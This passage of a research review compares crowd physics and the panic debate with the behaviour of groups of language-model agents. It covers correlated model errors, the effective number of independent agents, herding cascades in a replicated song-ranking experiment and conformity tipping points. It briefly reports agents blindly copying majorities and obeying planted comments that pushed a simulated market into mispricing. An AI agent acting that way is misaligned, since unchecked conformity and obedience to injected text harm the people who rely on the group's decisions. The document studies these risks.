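In *Temporal segmentation of motion propagation in response to an external impulse*, Feldmann, Chatagnon and colleagues (2024) divide each person's response to a push into three phases. A person first receives the push, then passes it on while still receiving it, and finally only passes it on. During the middle phase, the person behind is still pressing while the person in front is already moving.

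Five people are too few to show whether a push grows or fades over a longer distance. In *Propagation of controlled frontward impulses through standing crowds*, Feldmann, Adrian and Boltes (2025) repeated the experiment with rows of 20 people and blocks of up to 36. On average the push weakened along the row, mainly among the last few people it reached. Some pushes went through all 20 people, and in a few trials the push seemed to gain strength. When people stood staggered, like bricks in a wall, the push spread sideways and moved more people, each a shorter distance.

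The experiment with longer rows also corrected an earlier finding, from rows of five people, that spacing made no difference to the speed of a push. In rows of 20, a push of 100 newton-seconds travelled at about 2.6 metres per second when people stood close together and 1.8 when they stood at elbow distance. Whether the volunteers were warned of the push or were busy reciting the alphabet backwards had no significant effect on how far or how fast it travelled, so passing on a push apparently depends little on attention.

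If a single push usually fades, a crush needs a continuing source of force. In Itaewon, that force came from people at the back, who pressed forward for hours. In a waiting crowd, people's constant effort to keep their balance may add to it, as in the simulation with separate legs and upper bodies. But the people in the pushing experiments were healthy adults on soft mats, all facing the same way and pushed from one direction, so the speeds and distances may be different in a real crowd.

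### A simulated crowd with no exit

Most evacuation models measure how quickly people get out, so they don't help when the exits are closed. Shen and Chen (2026), in *Macroscopic wall pressure and microscopic contact load in crowds without egress*, therefore simulated 400 people in a closed square hall and recorded the average pressure on the walls and the hardest single blow anyone received. After a collision, the simulated people turn partly towards members of their own group and, if they are near a wall, partly away from it. The full version adds social forces between people and has everyone try to move towards one side of the hall, as if towards a stage.

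Attraction to the stage alone raised the pressure on the walls about twentyfold. In the full version, settings that lowered this pressure often made the hardest blow worse, and vice versa. People who turn away from the walls and towards their group stay in the middle of the hall, where they hit one another instead. A safety measure can therefore look successful because it moves the danger to where nobody is measuring it.

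Shen and Chen describe their simulated crowd as dense, but 400 people in a square 31.25 metres wide is only 0.4 people per square metre, a tenth of the critical density in Pamplona. They model people as rigid discs that bounce off each other. The hardest collisions reached about 880 newton-seconds, enough to change a 60-kilogram person's speed by almost 15 metres per second, which is faster than any human can run. Because the simulation describes moving people who collide, its trade-off remains a hypothesis for crowds in which people can hardly move.

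### The dispute about panic

None of the physical findings so far involve panic, but Helbing and colleagues made it central to how they presented their escape model in 2000. *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"* (Haghani and Ronchi, 2023) compared that presentation with later research and with the sources cited for it, and found that some of those sources contradict it. One, about behaviour in fires, is titled *The myth of panic*. Another, a study of a crush that killed 11 people before a concert by The Who in 1979, concluded that panic had not caused the deaths. Most of the struggling came from people trying to escape the crush.

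Haghani and Ronchi also object to the signs the 2000 paper uses to identify panic. People who hurry are not necessarily panicking. Arches form at narrow doors even in ordinary laboratory experiments, and a jam builds up whenever people arrive faster than the passage can let them through. On pushing, they argue that the evidence does not support the idea that people compete when their lives are in danger, citing a laboratory simulation of a mass evacuation and research on the passengers of the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that ran aground off Italy in 2012. Chatagnon and colleagues similarly conclude from eyewitness accounts, videos and interviews that people in extreme crowding mostly stay calm and help one another.

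Schadschneider and colleagues agree that panic is rare but cite the ferry Estonia, which sank in the Baltic in 1994, killing 852 people, as an exception. Once death was imminent, most people on board fought for their own survival or that of close relatives. Considerate behaviour also seems to break down more easily when there is something to gain than when a danger threatens everyone. Their examples include a distribution of free saris in Uttar Pradesh and the opening of an IKEA store in Jeddah, both in 2004. And if everyone else is already fighting for the exit, joining in is not irrational. The evidence therefore suggests that panic is not the usual cause of crowd disasters, but it does not show that people always cooperate.

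Modellers can reply that their main results concern high density and hold whether or not anyone panics. In the 2000 equations, the contact forces depend on how closely people press together and how hard they try to move, whatever their reasons. Schadschneider and colleagues, citing a well-known study by Mintz, write that a blockage at a door requires some reward for getting through, while people's emotional state is not essential. They attribute ordinary jams to the fact that two people cannot occupy the same space.

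This reply is convincing for the contact forces, and the films from Pamplona strengthen it. It does not support the rules about impatience and copying, because those are claims about how people make decisions.

### Copying depends on the situation

Experiments show that people in an evacuation respond to what others do. According to Haghani and Ronchi, this influence varies in strength with the size of the crowd, how well people know the building and how urgent the situation seems. People also consider other things when they choose a way out, and they do not all blindly follow one route.

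The follow weight p in the 2000 model cannot represent this because it has the same value for everyone throughout a run. A realistic value would differ between a caretaker who knows every corridor and a first-time visitor, and it would change when smoke hid the signs. The grid model of Kirchner and Schadschneider comes closer because it represents knowledge of the building separately, but it also gives everyone the same knowledge.

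Measuring p in a real crowd is also difficult. If two people leave by the same door, one may have copied the other, or both may have known the way. To tell which, an experimenter has to know what each would have done alone. Schadschneider and colleagues note that researchers have described herding in animals but can hardly measure it in human crowds. They advise against using the word "herding" for people, partly because it suggests that people in a crowd stop thinking for themselves.

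### Testing "faster is slower" and the column at the exit

Experiments have given mixed support to the prediction that a crowd leaves more slowly when everyone tries to leave faster, but they have produced the blockages thought to cause the slowdown. Schadschneider and colleagues describe a 1911 experiment in which Dieckmann asked volunteers to get through a door as fast as possible, and they wedged together on the first attempt. In later experiments with competing volunteers, Müller saw temporary blockages only at openings narrower than 1.8 metres. At 1.2 metres or less the flow came in strong pulses, and below 1 metre it sometimes stopped altogether.

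Blockages do not necessarily slow the whole evacuation, though. In Müller's experiments, the flow was higher when people competed than under normal conditions, despite the interruptions. Haghani and Ronchi report an experiment in which volunteers got out considerably faster when they left forcefully but without aggression than when they were calm and patient. People who try harder may lose time in blockages but gain more by closing gaps quickly.

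Haghani and Ronchi suggest another explanation. Nobody can observe how fast a person in a jam would like to walk, so it is unclear how "try harder" translates into the model's desired speed. Ordinary people at a door may always be in the range where more effort still helps, and only much more violent pushing would take them beyond it. If so, the effect could exist without mattering in most evacuations. Testing this would require force that is unsafe for volunteers. Some researchers have used ants and mice instead, but Haghani and Ronchi do not accept such experiments as a valid test for humans.

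Schadschneider and colleagues cite an experiment by Muir and colleagues in which widening an opening from 50 to 60 centimetres increased the number of temporary blockages. At 50 centimetres everyone could see that only one person would fit, but the wider gap may have tempted two people to try at once. A simulation with fixed desired speeds and directions would miss this effect because the width changed what people tried to do.

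The evidence is similarly uncertain for placing a column off-centre in front of an exit. One experiment found that a column increased the flow by about 30 per cent, but only at a single door 82 centimetres wide. Schadschneider and colleagues point out that people in a real emergency might see the column as another obstacle, or fail to see the exit behind it. They also consider such narrow doors unsuitable for large numbers of people. According to Haghani and Ronchi, later tests have confirmed the effect in some cases and contradicted it in others. A planner who can afford a wider exit has little reason to rely on a column.

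### What nobody has measured

Even the basic relation between density and flow is uncertain. In the planning guides and measurements that Schadschneider and colleagues compare, flow peaks at anywhere from 1.75 to 7 people per square metre, and walking stops at anywhere from 3.8 to 10. Differences in culture, the purpose of the walk and the method of measurement may explain part of this spread. Two fluid models, each based on published data, could therefore give different predictions of whether a crowd of 5 people per square metre is still moving.

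New data sets have only partly closed the gap. In *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics*, Chatagnon and colleagues mention recordings from the 2022 Festival of Lights in Lyon, with nearly 7,000 individual paths. Densities there reached 4 people per square metre, the density at which the collective motion in Pamplona began. Above that density, cameras can record how a crowd moves but not the forces inside it. Laboratories can measure forces, but only in small groups. A few researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by sending people in motion-capture suits into the crowd at punk concerts.

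Experiments have also focused far more on how people react to a push than on where the pushes in a real crowd come from and how strong they are. Chatagnon and colleagues know of no published measurement of the point at which people are wedged too tightly to move. Evacuation drills cannot reproduce the stress of a real emergency. A model that matches a drill can therefore still mispredict how people escape a fire, and one that fits a low-density crowd can mispredict a crush.

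These gaps affect the exact numbers more than the physical explanation. In Pamplona, a cheerful crowd moved people against their will once it was dense enough, and in the laboratory, pushes travelled through people who expected them. Crushes are thus mainly a physical problem of too many people in too little space. The psychological rules have much less support. The evidence on copying shows that people influence one another to varying degrees but is far from confirming the formula with p, and the impatience rule is still an assumption. This is a problem for applying crowd models to AI agents, because the best-confirmed part of the models concerns bodies, and the copying rule, which doesn't require bodies, is among the least certain.

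## Which parts of a crowd model apply to AI agents

A crowd model combines assumptions about bodies with assumptions about decisions. Most of the assumptions about bodies have no counterpart among AI agents, but those about decisions have at least rough ones. Crowd models don't include shared faults, an important cause of failure among agents.

| Part of the crowd model | What it does in a human crowd | Counterpart among AI agents |
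|---|---|---|
| Bodies that exclude one another | Restrict contact to a few neighbours | None |
| Momentum | Keeps people moving after they want to stop | None, though some actions cannot be undone |
| Sliding friction | Locks people together at a door, so that haste reduces the flow | None, though some services slow down under load for other reasons |
| Injury | Turns people into casualties and obstacles | None; the harm falls mostly on people outside the group |
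| Maximum density | Limits how many people can be in one place | None; any number of agents can choose the same thing |
| Follow weight (p) | Mixes a person's own direction with that of the neighbours | Tendency to copy other agents' choices |
| Traces on the floor | Show where others have walked | Shared records and popularity counts |
| Doors | Limit how many get through per second | Rate limits, computing power, locks, budgets |
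| Impatience | Raises the desired speed after a delay | Repeated requests after a failure |
| No such term | – | Shared fault |

### What bodies do in a crowd

Bodies make a crowd deadly, but they also limit how a disturbance spreads, because people can push only those within reach. At the speed measured in tightly packed rows, a push would take about 19 seconds to cross the square in Pamplona, and it would probably fade long before reaching the other side. Bodies also take up space, which limits how many people can fit in one place. And a crowd grows slowly because everyone has to walk in, as happened in the hours before the crush in Itaewon.

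AI agents have none of these limits. An operator can start a thousand copies of an agent at once, and a single message can reach all of them. They can all act on it before anyone has seen a result, and they can all choose the same supplier or edit the same file. A planner who sees a crowd building up can still close an entrance, but a group of agents may give no such warning.

A message sent to everyone can also affect agents and people differently. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), groups of agents that received only a tip about the roads settled near the equilibrium, the division of traffic at which nobody gains by switching roads. Groups that also received a warning got stuck in one pattern.

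Momentum and injury apply only partly to AI agents. A dense crowd cannot stop at once, whereas an agent can reverse its choice at the next step, though it may be unable to undo the effects of its last choice, such as a payment or a deleted file. An agent that crashes while holding a lock, which reserves a file for one program at a time, can obstruct others much as an injured pedestrian does, but its own crash is rarely the harm that matters. A crush simulation can count casualties among its simulated pedestrians, but a simulation of agents needs a separate measure of what they do to people and property outside the group.

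The physics in a crowd model does apply to robots. *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives* (2025) describes robots that head for random goals on a square floor and stop whenever another robot is in the way. At high densities they jammed, and the change from free movement to jams was sharp. Enough randomness in their headings broke up even a jam containing almost all of them. Delivery robots in a warehouse may therefore need a crowd model that includes physics, but the software that assigns their deliveries does not.

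### Choosing who counts as a neighbour

A software designer can reproduce some of the effects of physical bodies by limiting which agents see one another. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) gave each pedestrian in a conventional crowd simulator a language model that interpreted what the pedestrian perceived and chose its mood, expression and way of moving. Pedestrians could see others up to 8 metres away, unless a wall or another body blocked the view, and could hear a scream from 20 metres. No rule passed emotions between pedestrians, but alarm still spread outwards from the first frightened ones as a travelling front. The limited range of sight and hearing presumably produced this front, because agents that all received the same alarm at once would have no reason to react in order of distance.

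The language models in that simulation stand in for people, as they do in most related work. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation of about 13,000 people at a university graduation, in which GPT-4.1 made their decisions and a rule-based program controlled their movement. *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of people fleeing a moving threat in a public plaza, where 89.5 per cent of those who knew of a usable exit got out, compared with 1.05 per cent of those who did not. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) studies traffic jams using simulated cars driven by language models. No published study appears to use a crush simulator to predict how a deployment of software agents will fail, so the evidence on whether crowd models transfer to such agents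 is indirect.

Limiting what agents see may only delay their influence on one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, model a debate in which agents revise their answers over several rounds. An agent outside the majority looks at a few randomly chosen peers in each round and adopts the most common answer with probability α for each peer who holds it. Once most agents agree, the remaining disagreement shrinks roughly as

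disagreement left = disagreement at the start × (1 − α)^(peers seen per round × rounds)

For a given α, the remaining disagreement depends only on the number of peers seen per round multiplied by the number of rounds. With α = 0.2, seeing one peer in each of six rounds leaves about 26 per cent of the disagreement, and so does seeing six peers in one round. Experiments with language models closely matched this prediction. A push through a row of people, by contrast, usually arrives late and weakens with distance. The formula assumes that agents meet new peers at random in every round, so fixed, separate neighbourhoods might still preserve disagreement for longer.

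### Copying, traces, doors and impatience

The follow weight p has to be redefined for AI agents because it averages directions, and an agent choosing between two suppliers can't choose their average. For agents, copying has to mean that the probability of choosing an option rises with the number of others who chose it. Experiments can measure how quickly this probability rises.

Herding also depends on how many others an agent can see. In Helbing and colleagues' smoky room, herding grew with p and with πR²ρ, the number of people within the distance R at which people notice one another. If R were 10 metres instead of 5, the formula would give more people than the room contained, so everyone near the middle would be following everyone else. Agents that read one shared feed are always in that situation. In *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) note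 that assuming everyone interacts with everyone makes the mathematics manageable but is hardly realistic for human society. The assumption may be accurate for agents that share a feed, which would make their behaviour easier to calculate than a crowd's.

Shared records are quite similar to the traces left on the floor in grid models, except that the traces fade, while a count of likes or downloads keeps growing unless somebody programs it to decay. In the grid model of Kirchner and Schadschneider, traces became misleading once people stuck in the jam left them too. A download count has the same weakness because it records that others picked a tool but not whether the tool worked. If the result also holds for agents, they should do better with a count of completed tasks than with a count of attempts, but this prediction still needs testing.

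Bottlenecks have the clearest counterparts in systems of AI agents. A rate limit, which caps how many requests a service accepts per minute, works much like the width of a door. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of energy, bandwidth or computing power from a system with a fixed capacity. How crowded such a system gets depends on its capacity ratio, the number of agents it can serve divided by the number that may request a unit.

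It is less clear whether "faster is slower" applies, because the effect at a door depends on friction. If a service accepts 100 requests a minute and discarding the rest takes no work, it will serve 100 a minute however many arrive. Sending requests faster then only changes which ones are served. But if rejecting a request takes work, or failed requests leave locks behind, the service may complete fewer tasks as demand rises. A similar slowdown could therefore occur without friction, but an engineer would have to measure the service under load to find out.

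Impatience in a crowd model corresponds to an AI agent retrying a failed request. The impatience rule for crowds is an assumption, but an automatic retry rule is part of the code, so an engineer can read it and change it, for instance by making agents wait longer after each failure. The rule is less certain when a language model determines whether the agent retries. Durupinar gives the language model a "felt pressure", the share of an agent's desired speed that it is failing to reach, and the model's output determines how the agent reacts. Felt pressure has almost the same form as the impatience of Helbing and colleagues.

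### Faults without contact

The pedestrians in the 2000 escape model are nearly identical, but they behave differently because they stand in different places. Helbing and colleagues still had to vary their body width, because in perfectly symmetrical arrangements the forces could balance exactly and the crowd would lock up. Copies of an AI agent have no positions to distinguish them, so they may all make the same choice when given the same prompt and data.

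In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), 16 language models and a group of people answered questions such as naming any city in the world, and were rewarded for giving a different answer from another player. Copies of the same model still matched 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people, according to *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), which cites the result. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models were told that they were playing against copies of themselves. This helped when both copies had to choose the same action. When they had to choose different actions, it could push both towards the same one, because neither was told which role to take.

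Shared data can cause the same problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models and the rest bought and sold at random. When the language models had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the true value. In another test, they all read eight comments per round that claimed the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told them to use the lower estimate. When only language models traded, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. This partly measures obedience, since the models were told which estimate to use. The two tests still show that agreement among agents can stabilise or destabilise a system, depending on whether their shared information is accurate.

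People can share an error too, for example when every visitor follows the same wrong sign. A crowd model can represent this by giving everyone the same wrong direction, but only if the modeller knows about the sign beforehand. With language models, people may not notice a shared error until many of the models fail at once.

### The effective number of independent agents

A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of having many agents. Suppose each of N agents makes an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation c. The variance of the average error contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

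variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)cσ²] / N² = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)c]

For n independent agents it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would be equally reliable:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)c]

Leslie Kish developed this correction for surveys in which people from the same cluster give similar answers. With N = 100 and c = 0.2, it gives 100/20.8, or about 4.8. A thousand agents would count as 4.98, and the result can't exceed 1/c, which is 5, however many agents are added.

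| Error correlation c | 10 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The limit exists because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between agents. Ross and colleagues write the same variance as (1 − c)σ²/N + cσ². As N grows, the first term approaches zero, leaving cσ². They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and subtracted each model's response to the gap between price and true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. By this measure, averaging even a very large group would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent traders.

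### How strongly language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On a set with more answer options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as for models. But a tempting answer can still make a majority vote wrong if enough models choose it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while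 the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a judgement counted as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only 6.8 per cent of the panel's shortfall. Human judgements are not fully independent either, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 across three data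 sets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

Copies of one model are much more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.7, and the effective number of independent agents stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 whether 5 or 40 copies took part. Ten copies betting together were right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation.

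Training explains part of this similarity. Many developers adjust their models towards answers that people prefer. Begin and colleagues found that this step raised the correlation between agents from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Making the answers more random also lowered it, but too much randomness made the answers worse. Agents running different models had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents.

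Buying models from different developers brings a smaller benefit than replacing copies with different models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. To see what that difference is worth, suppose each of two agents wrongly accepts a share q of false claims. The share that both accept is

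both wrong = q² + c × q × (1 − q)

With q = 0.1, this gives 1 per cent for independent agents, 3.3 per cent for agents from different families (c = 0.26) and 4.2 per cent for agents from the same family (c = 0.36). A second agent from another family still lets through more than three times as many errors as an independent one would. The benefit of using different families was even less certain in the measurements. Pairs from different families both accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family, but with a second type of classifier the same-family pairs accepted fewer. Choosing a more accurate second agent may matter more than choosing one from a different developer.

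The mistakes of more capable models can be more correlated. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate overall, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the trading scenarios of Ross and colleagues, correlation also rose with general capability, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Better models err less often, so they may share fewer mistakes in total, but asking another model is less likely to catch those that remain. Models can also err in the same direction. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), models judging live markets tended to be too optimistic together.

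| Study | Agents | Error correlation c | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one model | about 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 agents with different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | pairs from the same family | 0.36 | at most 2.8 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | pairs from different families | 0.26 | at most 3.8 |

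The last two rows give the limit 1/c, assuming that a large group has the same correlation as the pairs. The studies use different tasks and models, so a deployment needs its own measurement. The result also depends on which correlation is used. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates that five models provide the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluations, but it uses the correlation of all their verdicts, so agreement on correct answers also lowers the figure.

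### When the effective number is too optimistic

The formula describes how reliable a group's average is, but a group whose average looks reliable can still fail completely at times. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. In one such group, either one agent or all three are wrong on every task, and all three are wrong a quarter of the time. In another, either none or two are wrong on every task, so all three never fail together. The formula gives both groups an effective number of 3, because c is 0 in each.

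Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics questions. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent figure rests on only 17 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Still, a safety assessment that uses only pairwise correlations may underestimate how often every agent approves the same mistake, which no vote or choice among their answers can correct.

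The value of c can change once agents read one another's answers. In the debates of Bertalanič and Fortuna, agreement on mathematics problems with free-form answers rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after the agents had seen their peers' answers. Thirty debating agents then provided as much variety as about 1.8 independent answers, compared with about 6 when each agent only reconsidered its own answer. Some of this convergence was useful, since more agents moved from wrong to right than the reverse. Even so, measuring agents separately can overstate how independent they will be in use. Mixing different models lowered the correlation, but changing how the agents communicated did not remove the limit.

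### What is left without contact forces

A critic could object that a crowd model without contact forces has nothing specific to crowds left in it. The "faster is slower" effect at a door depends on friction, and the circling in Pamplona depends on bodies in a confined space. Copying and sudden changes in group behaviour also occur outside crowds. Castellano and colleagues review crowds alongside opinions, languages and applause, and start from the Ising model of a magnet. In that model, each small magnet tends to line up with its neighbours while heat disturbs it, and below a critical temperature most of them point the same way. Someone who wants to know when agents will start to behave alike could use the Ising model as a starting point, without simulating a crowd.

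The reason dense crowds are predictable strengthens this objection. *Social Physics* (2026) points out that they can move much like grains, even though each person has intentions. People in a crush can barely act on their intentions, so a physicist can predict some of the crowd's movement without knowing what anyone wants. Software agents never reach that state. However many of them share a system, the outcome depends on their decisions, which are the least certain part of a crowd model.

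One defence of applying crowd models to AI agents is that the behaviour of a large group often does not depend on the details of its individuals. Castellano and colleagues make this argument for social models in general, but add that symmetries, the number of dimensions and conservation laws do matter. Pedestrians move on a two-dimensional floor, and their number changes only when someone enters or leaves. Agents reading a shared feed have no physical distance between them, and an operator can copy them at will. The argument therefore gives little support for applying results about pedestrians to these agents, and more support for borrowing from models in which everyone can influence everyone.

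The method used in crowd simulation can be applied to AI agents without the physical forces. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes measuring how language models make trading decisions, feeding those decisions into a simulated market, and finding the number of agents at which their correlation causes a crash. Engineers simulate exits in much the same way to find out how many people a hall can safely hold. Groups of agents also seem to have thresholds. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, the researcher De Marzo describes groups of individually well-behaved agents that reach a tipping point through conformity alone.

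Pierucci and colleagues require such a simulation to produce the collective failure, identify the process that causes it, and agree with evidence from real use. Crowd research shows why producing the failure is not enough. The escape model of 2000 reproduced jams at doors, but later evidence did not support panic as the usual cause of crowd disasters. A simulation of AI agents could likewise reproduce a crash but misidentify its cause.

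The objection is therefore convincing against reusing the equations, but not against using the method, which crowd engineers share with several other fields. At least one specific result from crowds, the advantage of moderate copying in the smoky room, may also apply to agents. Helbing and colleagues attribute this advantage to a division of labour, which does not require bodies but does require searchers who start in different directions. By the formula for averages, 90 agents looking for a solution with an error correlation of 0.4 would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones. This number is only a rough guide because the formula was not made for searches, but a group of near-identical agents might have few discoveries to copy, whatever its follow weight.

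## Experiments in which AI agents see one another's choices

Researchers have tested whether AI agents copy one another by showing language models what other agents chose and recording what the models then chose. In most of these experiments the agents followed the majority, often more closely than people do, but in a series of trading experiments they hardly did so at all. The difference seems to depend mainly on what other information the agents had.

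### Forty-eight unfamiliar songs

The largest experiment copies Music Lab, a well-known study of people that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants in their own "world", one of eight that developed separately, had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds because early downloads attracted more downloads.

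Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran a version of this study with 168,480 AI agents based on 13 language models. Each agent received an age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. Each recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent's turn. For each model, the agents in one world saw no counts. In eight "weak influence" worlds, they saw the counts next to the titles, which were listed in random order. In eight "strong influence" worlds, they also saw the counts, but the songs were listed from most to least recommended.

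To measure herding, they compared each song's share of all recommendations when agents saw the counts with its share when they did not:

divergence = Σ (share with counts) × log(share with counts ÷ share without counts)

The sum runs over all songs and is zero if the counts make no difference. Under weak influence, the agents' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab, and under strong influence it was about four times. These ratios overstate how much more the agents changed their choices, because divergence grows faster than the change in choices. Suppose two songs are equally popular without counts. If the counts shift their shares to 70 and 30 per cent, the divergence is 0.08. A shift to 90 and 10 per cent is twice as large but gives a divergence of 0.37.

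The counts also made the result depend heavily on chance. Under strong influence, a song's share differed by 2.4 percentage points on average between two worlds with the same model. That is more than the average song's entire share of 2.1 per cent (one forty-eighth). Between two groups of agents that saw no counts, the difference was 0.3 points.

Much of this unpredictability came from the first few agents. With Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the songs' shares among the first 30 agents under strong influence had a correlation of 0.998 with their shares among the remaining 690. The correlation with the songs' popularity in the world without counts was only 0.118. People depended less on early choices when the counts did not affect the order of the songs. In that part of Music Lab, the first 30 participants' choices had a correlation of 0.316 with later ones, while the songs' popularity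 without counts had a correlation of 0.740 with their popularity with counts. When the songs appeared in order of downloads, people's early choices also predicted later ones better than popularity without counts did.

An early mistake matters less if the group later corrects it. Hashemi and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of the choices in each world with the ranking from the world without counts. Among people, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Among AI agents, it was closer in some worlds and further away in others, and the average change under strong influence was near zero. Longer runs might have corrected the early mistakes, but 720 agents were not enough to do so reliably.

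Some models herded much less than others. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, diverged less than half as far as the rest, and GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The weak-influence correlation fell just short of statistical significance. Even the less susceptible models did not reliably correct themselves.

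The comparisons between models are more reliable than the comparison with people, because all the models did the same task. People heard music instead of reading lyrics, downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and could sample as many as they liked. Such details can affect the result, as the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75 when Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs instead of four. They did not run their version of the experiment with people, so they cannot say how much of the gap between agents and people comes from the design.

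People in Music Lab tended to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, whereas most of the models did not. Part of the apparent herding among people may therefore have been a habit of starting at the top, so the gap between people and models under strong influence may be even larger than it looks.

### When a group gets stuck

The song experiment shows that groups can lock onto early choices, but it gives no way to calculate when they will. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found a formula for this in a simpler task. They formed groups of 50 copies of a model and assigned each one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, one randomly chosen agent read a list of the others' opinions and named the opinion it wanted to support. It had no memory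 and did not know which opinion it had held before.

If the two opinions are A and B, the majority m is the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. The probability that an agent chooses A is

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh β(m + h)]

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The conformity strength β determines how sharply an agent responds to the majority. With β = 0, the agent chooses A or B with equal probability. The bias h is the agent's own lean towards A, measured on the same scale as m. An agent with h = 0.1 is undecided when m = −0.1, which means that 55 per cent of the others support B. An agent with h = 0.4 is undecided when 70 per cent of the others support B.

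De Marzo and colleagues fitted this curve to nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, and it described almost all the combinations of model and opinion pair well. The same curve appears in the Curie-Weiss model, a version of the Ising model in which every small magnet responds equally to all the others.

Suppose β = 2, the agents lean towards A, and 90 per cent of the group supports B, so m = −0.8. If h = 0.1, the next agent chooses A with a probability of ½ [1 + tanh(−1.4)], or about 6 per cent. That is less than the 10 per cent who already support A, so support for A falls. If h = 0.4, the probability is about 17 per cent, and support for A rises.

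On average, the group stops changing when the share of agents choosing A equals the share already supporting it. In terms of m, this condition is

m = tanh β(m + h)

For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the equation has three solutions. At m = 0.97 nearly everyone supports A, and at m = −0.93 more than 96 per cent support B. Both states are stable against small disturbances. The third solution, at about m = −0.2, is the tipping point between them. If fewer than about 60 per cent of agents support B at the start, the group tends towards A; otherwise it tends towards B.

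When nearly everyone supports B, the group is in a metastable state, which lasts a long time even though the members' own bias favors A. In a finite group, enough agents will eventually choose A by chance to end this state, but in the Curie-Weiss model the expected wait grows very quickly with group size.

A stronger bias makes the metastable state harder to maintain, and at a critical bias it disappears. At that point, the curve tanh β(m + h) only just touches the straight line m, so both have a slope of 1:

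β [1 − tanh² β(m + h)] = 1

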